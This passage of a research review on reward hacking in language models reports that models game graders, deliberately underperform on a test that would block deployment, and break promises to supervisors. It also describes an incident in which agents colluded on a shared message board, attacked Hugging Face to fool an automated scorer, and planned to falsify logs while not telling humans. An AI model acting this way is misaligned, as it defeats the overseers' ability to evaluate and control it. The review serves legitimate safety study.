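Some model families also seem more prone than others to generalize from a few cheats to a broader tendency to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI had more trouble than it expected getting models to learn to hack through reinforcement learning. In supervised tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to other problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did.

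### Whether deliberate cheating is a pursuit of reward

Turner regards nearly all of this as specification gaming. The usual reply is that cheating has changed since simple game-playing agents stumbled on exploits through trial and error. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then carry out a multi-step plan to get a high score.

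We would expect this of a reward-seeker, and it counts against the idea that every cheat is an isolated reflex, but it doesn't establish what the model wants. Turner lists four reasons why a model might write that it should do something to get more reward. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating the way AIs talk in its training text, wanting reward as a means to some other goal, or wanting reward for its own sake. The 2022 essay argued against only the last of these.

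The written reasoning can also be misleading. In some of the AISI experiments, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The resulting models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, so a search for mentions of reward would have missed these cheats.

Changing the consequences of a cheat is more informative than reading the model's reasoning. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions, and in some experiments Vaid changed only whether a cheat was labeled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, but most also copied one labeled as rejected.

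A system that cared only about its score should have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat. The copying looks more like imitation, although an agent might have thought the same cheat would be accepted on another attempt. The label made some difference, so the agents weren't ignoring the grader. Past success also affected what agents did later. When they moved to a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

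So far, this evidence mostly favours Turner. The strongest evidence on the other side came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew could be hacked. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce if the company put little effort into preventing hacking.

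Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader rewarded that. In simulations based partly on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it attacked outside computers to steal an answer key. In its reasoning at these points, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well on the task. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward.

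This pattern is very different from the one in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, where the model sabotaged safety research although doing so would not raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. They describe it as a system that seeks reward on the episode, which fits its behaviour much better than a general tendency to misbehave does.

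It is also hard to describe this as only specification gaming. The rarity of tampering in the 2024 experiment supported Turner's prediction, but that support is weaker now that a larger model, trained at much greater scale on tasks it could hack, has proved willing to tamper.

Hacker-Opus doesn't clearly refute Turner's forecast, though. The researchers chose the environments because they were hackable, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this was standard training. The forecast also requires a reliable preference for reward over finished work. A model that tampers to get a high score might still prefer finished work when it has to choose between the two, and its willingness to tamper doesn't show how often it would make that choice.

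## What o3 and Claude models reason about their graders

Hacker-Opus was a deliberate experiment, but OpenAI saw o3 reason more and more about graders without having intended it to. The change came during reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before it had any safety training.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe the change in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it was given, such as hidden tests that might run after it submits its code.

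A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction. Metagaming alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking, because the model can think about a grader and then ignore it.

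### How the reasoning grew

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested checkpoints of o3 on alignment evaluations, which tempt a model to lie, cheat or hide something, and on capability evaluations, which are hard engineering tasks. The model said it might be in a test of its alignment in 2% of alignment evaluation samples at first and 20.6% later, even though this stretch of training contained no alignment tasks. It never said this on the engineering tasks. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning found that metagaming in general rose on both kinds of evaluation.

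In one alignment evaluation, a model is under strong pressure to pursue a goal and must record measurements that exceed a permitted limit. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily during training. The reasoning hardly changed in length, so the rise can't be explained by the model writing more and having more chances to mention a grader. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly. It seems to have become more inclined to think about tests, rather than better at recognising them.

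How much the model reasoned about being evaluated depended on the consequences of its score. In one version of a quiz, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its developers from deploying it. In a second version, scoring below the same threshold would stop deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. In the second version, a good score serves almost any motive the model might have, so it has much less to work out.

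The late checkpoints also developed their own vocabulary. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to something outside the scenario that observes or scores the model. In five of the alignment evaluations, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose label for anything to do with deception, evaluation or AI safety. The researchers found these words only after a lot of manual reading, and a simple search for "reward" or "grader" would have missed them.

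The model's actions were sometimes aimed at the grader too. Checkpoints increasingly searched their working environment for a grader they assumed was there. On a later set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took an action aimed at the grader without mentioning it.

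More reasoning about graders didn't reliably produce worse behaviour. In another evaluation, the model privately answers a survey about possible upgrades to itself and must then give a copy to a safety board. The board will refuse the upgrades if the answers suggest the model wants power. Over training, the model considered more kinds of oversight and more theories about what the environment rewarded, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start, when the rate was already high. The researchers also found no sign of the generally malicious character that appeared in Anthropic's 2025 experiment on coding tasks.

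Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in o3's training environments over the same period. But a model's reliance on the grader can grow even when the grader is always right, as in the two-weight example. Thinking about what hidden tests will check can help a model write correct code, so training could reinforce such thinking without rewarding any cheating.

This would support Cotra's argument that understanding graders is useful on almost every task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise suspect that large amounts of reinforcement learning tend to select for metagaming in capable models. They report the same increase in more recent OpenAI training runs. But they didn't measure how much reward o3 gained by thinking about its graders, so the explanation is still a guess.

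### What later training changed

OpenAI gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. Its effect on metagaming varied enormously between environments.

One evaluation gives the model an impossible programming task and tests whether it falsely claims to have finished. Metagaming in that evaluation fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released model. In the evaluation with the measurements, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the quiz where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%.

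The second result may be a success, if the model learned to keep honest records because its developers want honesty. But the model may instead have learned that graders reward honest records and stopped writing this down, and safety training would reward both equally.

Developers can't resolve this by penalising any mention of graders in a model's written reasoning, because that gives the model an incentive to leave them out whether or not it has stopped thinking about them. Developers would then lose their evidence without knowing whether they had solved the problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are using models that still write out such reasoning to check other ways of detecting it.

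Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use than in these evaluations, which deliberately tempt the model. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations inside OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models. Both rates count only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### The odd number and the even number

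The alignment evaluations give a model an elaborate story to interpret, and researchers can't easily tell which part of it the model is responding to. The odd-number example from the start of this reference comes from a much simpler kind of test, in which a stray field hints at what a grader rewards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post on the o3 checkpoints, varies this test one detail at a time. In its version, following the hint means giving an odd number when the user wants an even one.

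The model responded to what the field's name meant. The researchers renamed the field to test whether the model followed the hint simply because it was there, much as a reader tends to assume that an odd detail in a short puzzle matters. When they called the field "cost" or "loss", which are normally minimized, the model stopped following the hint. When they called it "score" or "grade", later checkpoints followed the hint more often than earlier ones did. The post groups "evaluation" with "cost" and "loss", which is harder to explain because an evaluation isn't obviously something to avoid.

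The model might also have been confused about what the user wanted. The researchers tested this by telling it, in increasingly specific and emphatic terms, that they didn't want it to follow the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The model still sometimes followed the hint by the end of capabilities training. It also did so when the prompt warned that checks were almost certain, or that a human would read its reasoning. In some of those cases, it persuaded itself that the warning was a bluff.

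In another variation, the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The late checkpoint worked out the meaning in its reasoning, without running any code, and then followed the hint. A model that was merely distracted by a stray field would probably not have made the effort to decode it.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, however the researchers worded the instructions. Capabilities training therefore increased the behaviour, and something between the late checkpoint and release reduced it. The drop raises the same problem as the honest records. Schoen would bet that when the released model obeys the user in this test, it is often because it has recognised an alignment test, since its reasoning discusses this at length. But the researchers haven't yet tested whether that reasoning causes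 the behaviour.

If the prompt says that odd numbers lead to a penalty, the model may doubt it or treat it as part of the puzzle. The test measures which interpretation a checkpoint leans toward and how that changes with training, so the results don't show what the model would do if it were certain about the reward.

### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Written reasoning leaves out an unknown amount, so Anthropic has also looked for signs of reasoning about graders in its models' internal activity. It examined the written reasoning first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports on pre-release tests, describes early versions of the model working on simulated office tasks. The prompts didn't say that anyone would grade the work, but clues such as a bare computer with only one usable application suggested that the tasks didn't come from an ordinary user.

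In one task, the model had to write a promotional post without hashtags. It considered whether a grader would look for the shop's signature, then listed what the grader probably checked. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, rather than asking the user about the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model at that stage prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. It found no clear cases of this in the finished model, which behaved better overall than its predecessors.

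The hashtag example is less damning than the date example. A careful assistant would produce the same checklist by asking what the user wanted, so the word "grader" makes little difference. In the date example, a model trying to help the user would have pointed out that the date was impossible.

To look for reasoning that the model didn't write down, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at a given word into a short English description. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, took 50 random points from the model's output in each, and had another Claude model judge whether the descriptions referred to a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they referred to one even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, the model seemed to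 be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

Fifty points is a small part of a long episode, so the true rate may well be higher than 5%. But the tool's descriptions can include false details, and Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. A description that mentions a grader also doesn't prove that the thought affected the model's answer.

Anthropic tested for such an effect in its next study, reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one underlying model. The researchers worked with a different version of that model, so the final one may differ. They divided its coding environments into two groups, based on whether the risk of the model exploiting a grader was high or low. Signs of grader awareness were much more common in the high-risk group and increased there during training. A monitor that read only the written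 reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the internal tool did.

Most of this awareness was little more than recognition that a grader existed. To test whether it had any effect, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on a phrase about writing code with its activity on a similar phrase that also mentioned training and grading. The difference gave them a direction representing being graded, which they suppressed while the model worked.

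The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour in those environments also fell, and fell furthest when the researchers suppressed the direction most specifically about exploiting a grader.

This is like setting x_g to 0 in the two-weight example, and it is better evidence than any transcript that a representation of the grader helped a model earn reward. But the representation mostly helped with presentation. The researchers noticed little change in the code's content or in how the model approached the problem, though they didn't measure this. They also saw no marked increase in misbehaviour.

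Grader awareness was low when Anthropic staff used the model for real work. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. So other features of the training prompts must also trigger the habits. A model can learn to announce that it is obeying in a certain kind of coding task, as ChatGPT learned to mention goblins, without thinking about a grader each time.

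Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that during training the model voiced grader awareness more often in agentic coding tasks than in alignment tasks. On matched coding tasks, it did so about as often as Claude Opus 5. Yet Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. Grader awareness evidently doesn't have to come with cheating, so developers can't rely on counting mentions of graders to predict it.

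### What a model means by "reward"

Turner gave four readings of a model's statement such as "To get higher reward, I should do X." The model may be using loose language, imitating, seeking reward as a means to another goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

Loose language explains some of the evidence. The late o3 checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and Claude's list of what the grader would check closely matched what the user had asked for. But loose language doesn't explain the behavior in the toy environment well, because a model that only meant to serve the user should have given an even number once it knew that the user didn't want it to follow the hint.

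Imitation could explain where the talk of reward came from, but not why it increased between the early and late checkpoints, which had the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning might have strengthened an imitated way of thinking, but then the model would have been acting on its beliefs about graders, whatever their source, and would count as reward-seeking in the broad sense. The private meanings of words such as "scoreboard" also look more like a product of training than a copy from a story about AI.

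In the two remaining readings, the model does pursue reward, and people who have studied the same checkpoints disagree about which is right. According to Schoen, a common first reaction to the late checkpoint was that it just wanted reward on the current episode, and so was less worrying than a model with distant plans. Some transcripts support this. In the survey evaluation, the model tried to work out which answer would count as correct and added, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

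A commenter on the toy environment defends this view by arguing that a schemer, or a model that wanted influence in deployment, would have good reason to ignore such a crude hint. Following it would expose the model, and developers have methods that could remove the behaviour. On this view, the toy environment works rather like Mallen's honest test, in which a model that wants reward on the episode reveals itself.

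Schoen replies that nobody can tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or had a more distant goal. It had not yet had any safety training, so it had no particular reason to think that looking bad would have consequences. Even if it had considered the risk, it could have judged, correctly in Schoen's view, that one silly answer about a number wouldn't lead to expensive retraining. A model with a distant goal could also have learned to pursue reward out of habit, because doing so worked, without thinking about the goal each time. Its reasoning in the toy environment would then look exactly like that of a model that wanted reward for its own sake.

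The written reasoning doesn't help much because it is so convoluted. The model sometimes concluded that its developers really wanted the odd number, or that they wanted to see whether it was cunning enough to find that number. At other times, no reader could tell what it had concluded. An honest test would have the same problem, because almost any mention of reward led the model to speculate about what the testers wanted it to believe.

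Schoen argues that the evidence couldn't have ruled out that o3 was secretly pursuing a long-term plan. Schoen thinks such a plan was unlikely because o3 wasn't capable enough at long tasks, but being unable to rule one out will matter more for models that can carry out long tasks.

The quiz results support Schoen's caution. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, seemingly in part because of how a high score would affect its deployment or capabilities. A system that wanted only the reward on the current episode would not care about either. This counts against the view that reward on the episode explains everything o3 did. It isn't decisive, because the model may have thought the test rewarded underperforming, and the late checkpoint underperformed in only 1.7% of samples.

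More transcripts of the same kind are unlikely to show which of the rival motives a model has, since each can produce the same words. A more useful test is to change what the model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match, as Højmark and colleagues did with these checkpoints.

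## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

If a model comes to believe that its grader wants something else, its behaviour should change if it follows the grader, but not if it follows its user or developer and believes their wishes are unchanged. Højmark and colleagues based their July 2026 measurement of reward-seeking on this difference. They change the model's belief about the grader and count what the model then does, so they don't have to interpret its reasoning.

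### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. They describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to code that uses double quotation marks. A language model splits the description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos. The researchers then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

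Each test uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes, and the other learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks, with prompts that don't mention anyone's preferences. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

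Python treats the two kinds of quotation mark identically, so the task gives no reason to choose either. The other two features are also matters of style: whether to build a list with a single expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop, and whether code should catch errors and carry on or stop at the first one.

The documents also cover the programmers who use language models and a made-up European Union law on coding style. The researchers expected the law to have little influence and used it as a control. They matched the amount of text about each party to within about 500 tokens in 10 million. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so that the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

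### Why the prompt is the wrong place for the belief

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a model may not believe that OpenAI's leadership has a policy on quotation marks, or may recognise an open conflict between its grader and its developer as a test. In one such prompt, the late o3 checkpoint noted that the grader preferred double quotes, then wondered whether the real test was to obey OpenAI even if that lowered its grade. It used single quotes.

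Højmark and colleagues tried the easier method anyway. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoints shifted towards whatever they were told the grader preferred, but the late one didn't consistently shift more. The results also depended on trivial details. In two comparisons, GPT-5.5 shifted towards the grader's stated preference by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added a line labelling the task "subtle_bug", it shifted away from that preference by 9 and 5 points.

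The researchers think the late checkpoint's habit of reasoning about tests made the comparison unreliable. They base this partly on the prompts not showing the increase in reward-seeking they expected, which is not a strong reason to reject a method. However, the late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, so it would have responded less to anything in a prompt. The documents are probably more reliable evidence than the prompts, but the two methods showed different trends.

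Changing only one belief doesn't work either. The researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that a European law required comprehensions. The model began to use comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model that learns only about the grader's preference could similarly infer that users want the same thing, and then follow that preference to help them. Højmark and colleagues point out that the training may also just make comprehensions more salient to the model. Teaching each copy about both styles, and that the grader and another party disagree about which to use, deals with both problems.

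### The gap in log-odds

Let R be the share of a copy's answers that have some feature f, such as double quotes. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f)

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers use log-odds because a feature that is already very common or very rare has little room to change. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. To avoid infinite values, they add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it, so 0 out of 300 becomes 1 out of 302.

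A variant of the two-weight model makes it clearer what the gap measures. Suppose the log-odds of using f are b + w_g·x_g + w_d·x_d. Here b is the model's ordinary taste, and x_g and x_d are +1 if the grader or the developer wants f and −1 if they want the opposite. One copy has x_g = 1 and x_d = −1, and the other has the signs reversed. Subtracting gives

gap = 2(w_g − w_d)

The model's ordinary taste cancels out, so the gap measures the difference between the grader's influence and the developer's. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model ignores both or gives them equal weight. A gap that grows during training could mean that the grader has gained influence or that the developer has lost it.

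### The promise to a supervisor

In one test of honesty, an agent has a programming task that it can finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The agent can admit that it is stuck, or it can make the promise and break it.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. With about 300 trials for each copy, they broke the promise at these rates:

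| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, 87% and 9% correspond to log-odds of 1.90 and −2.31, which differ by 4.2. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint.

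The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it had any of this training, so the documents did not teach an honest model to lie. Learning that the grader rewards finishing made little difference, and most of the gap came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate to well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made any model more honest. This makes the late checkpoint's 87% more informative, because that copy had also learned that the leadership strictly demands honesty, yet it still broke its promise about as often as before. The added text about honesty can't explain the 78-point gap, since both copies had it.

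In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule and considered admitting that it couldn't do the task. It then reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests and mark the attempt as failed, so it made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The researchers picked this example for its clarity.

The promise test closely resembles situations in the documents, so the copies might have learned a response to that particular dilemma. Højmark and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

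### Fourteen programming tests

For the three matters of style, the researchers set every pair of parties against each other, training 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks. Four were the tests they used on other models, including the promise test. In the other ten, the agent faced a conflict such as whether to disable a monitoring system. In all 14, the researchers scored only the style of the code.

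Averaged over the 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favour almost certainly grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or the law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. In particular, the gap between the leadership and the law didn't shift in the law's favour, so the grader's growing lead over the leadership probably doesn't come from the model caring less in general about what the leadership wants.

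The trend was uneven, however. In 27 of the 42 comparisons between the grader and another party, the researchers put the probability of an increase above 95%. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the probability of an increase relative to users was only 17%. On programming exercises that an agent solves in several steps, the probabilities ranged from 60% to 81%. Those exercises are closer to ordinary programming work than most of the other tests, so the weak trend there limits what we can conclude about everyday use.

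The late checkpoint also mentioned the grader preferences described in the documents more often in its reasoning. On the ten added tests, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Every checkpoint answered direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly, so the early checkpoint had learned them too.

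When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers that correctly recalled the grader's preferences, the average gap still grew. This is a weak check, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added tests qualified, and on several tests none did. The gap may therefore have grown partly because the model recalled the grader's preferences more readily, and not only because it gave them more weight once recalled. Either change would make the model's behaviour depend more on its grader.

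A harder objection is that graders are more closely related to code than company leaders or European laws are. As a model becomes a better programmer, thinking about code might bring the grader to mind for that reason alone. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to code, but they haven't yet done so. The rise on the ten added tests is some evidence against this objection, because those tasks are less like routine programming.

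### Checking the method on models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 follows, so a result for o3 can't show whether the method works. The researchers therefore trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). They told the model whom to please in situations where the three disagreed, and kept the attempts that pleased that party. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts to present pleasing that party as the model's own goal, and trained on the rewritten attempts.

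On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points in how often it used comprehensions.

The version trained to please users partly failed the check. On the other three sets of tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version learned least well to please its assigned party. When asked directly whom it aimed to please, this version named users 82% of the time, whereas the other two named their assigned parties 99% and 94% of the time.

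That explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result. Compared with the original model, though, the gap moved towards users on all four sets of tasks. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whom a single version follows, and the main o3 result is such a comparison.

Redwood Research's two reward hackers, the models that had learned to rewrite their unit tests, provided a more independent check because Højmark's group had no part in training them. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacker. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b hacker was the stronger reward-seeker of the two.

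The documents didn't mention rewriting tests or any other cheat these models had learned, and a habit of rewriting tests wouldn't make a model more likely to use the style of list a grader likes. The larger gaps therefore suggest that training on a few exploits also made the models more responsive to graders in general. This is some of the best evidence that reward hacking isn't entirely a collection of separate habits. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was small, though, and its gaps on the promise test were small or even favoured the other party. This is partly because it almost never wrote code that catches errors on that test, which made the estimates very uncertain.

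### How deep the new beliefs go

The method assumes that a model comes to believe what the documents describe. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs of doubt and found only one, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. The search could find only doubts that the models wrote down. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which may realise that somebody has altered their beliefs.

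A model can also profess a belief that it holds only shallowly. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose faults in training tasks. The model defended this view even when challenged. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack, hoping that the new belief would stop the hacking from spreading into general misbehaviour, as inoculation prompting did in the same experiment. But the model misbehaved more than models that had learned to hack without ever seeing the documents.

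Another set of documents worked much better. These described reward hackers as judging moral questions by consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After the model learned to hack, it judged more by consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but don't easily override old ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and their documents may have been too few or badly designed.

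This is fairly reassuring about the tests of coding style, since a model is unlikely to have firm prior beliefs about which quotation marks its grader prefers. There is more reason to worry about the honesty test, because one copy had to learn that OpenAI's leadership puts finishing tasks ahead of honesty, which probably contradicts what it had learned before. But that copy's behaviour did change a lot. Jose and Stastny examined how a belief affects what a model learns from later training, whereas Højmark's group needed the belief to affect only what the model did next.

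The documents may also change more than the intended beliefs. In a separate test, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties took the action their own party wanted in about 70% of trials before this training and about 40% afterwards, although each still favoured its own party over the others. After training on the documents, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited the test file in only 2% of trials, no more than the original model did. It still got an impossible test to pass in 39% of trials, compared with 16% for the original model.

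Højmark and colleagues list several other limits. They had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before they got reliable results, so if the method finds no gap in a new model, the documents may be the reason. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and in more complex tasks the models sometimes failed to use what they had learned. The documents about one party might be more convincing than those about another, though this would affect the size of a gap more than its growth between checkpoints. A party the researchers left out might matter more to the model than the grader does. The evidence about training comes from a single run of a single model.

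As of December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the o3 measurements. Højmark's group has released its documents, so others can use the method on open models, but only OpenAI can provide the o3 checkpoints.

### Following a grader and wanting reward

These experiments give the most direct evidence so far that a language model's behaviour can depend on what it believes its grader rewards. Transcripts in which a model discusses graders don't show whether this affects its behaviour, but here the researchers changed the model's belief and its behaviour changed to match. In o3, this dependence grew during ordinary capabilities training, as did its explicit reasoning about graders. The dependence is reward-seeking in the broad sense, and habits that don't depend on the grader can't explain it.

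The results don't show why the model follows its grader. A model that wants reward for its own sake would break its promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing, and so would a model that wants good scores to protect some other goal.

The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, so we can't infer from these figures how the released o3 would behave. Applying the method before and after safety training could help show whether that training changes whom a model follows or only what it believes graders reward. Finished models can also have this tendency, since the original gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI released already leaned towards the grader.

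Turner's forecast still stands, since following a grader's wishes is not an attempt to influence the reward signal. The promise test comes close to another of Turner's conditions, a choice between reward and finished work. The copy of the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewards honesty could finish the task only by breaking its promise and giving up reward, which it did 9% of the time. But leaving the task unfinished was also the honest choice, so the model may have had a reason other than reward to prefer it. The forecast also requires the same preference across varied tasks. Researchers could test the choice more cleanly by using documents in which the grader gives full marks to an empty file, then checking whether the model still writes the program its user asked for.

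## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and what the agents were after

Højmark and colleagues deliberately gave o3 its beliefs about graders. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents formed a false belief about their own grader and acted on it for days.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face.

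The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the investigators know, the research model, unlike Hacker-Opus, wasn't built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks were unsolved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

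Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task without doing the task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its string. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to cheat on the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

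### The reasons the agents gave

The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It listed every reason it found, so one agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
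| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. These two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might have sought the record of an earlier attempt to learn about the scoring. The investigators also had no time to check the labels carefully.

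OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also says many agents were still working on the attack days after they had found the right string, because of what they believed about the grader. So the two accounts differ less than they first appear to.

Cotra, who made the 2022 argument about varied training, helped investigate the attack. Cotra had expected to find agents stealing answer keys, but concluded that most were seeking information that would help them undermine the scorer. Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any previously documented misalignment, partly because of these motives. The agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been concerned about human investigators rather than an automated scorer.

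The agents knew the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this and found no agent that had decided the hacking was part of the exercise. One acknowledged that the hacking was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to a particular step, such as emailing a real researcher from a hacked system, but carried on with the rest. In about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

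A misunderstanding of the rules therefore can't explain the attack. Most of these agents put something ahead of what they knew OpenAI wanted.

### Whether each agent wanted its own reward

Each agent may have wanted a high reward on its own episode. An evaluation measures a model without training it, so there was technically no reward, but a model that learned to pursue reward in training might well pursue a passing score on one.

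This explains why the agents cared so much about the scorer. It also explains why some wanted to falsify the record of their actions. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' collection showed a clear interest in doing so, and in the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer.

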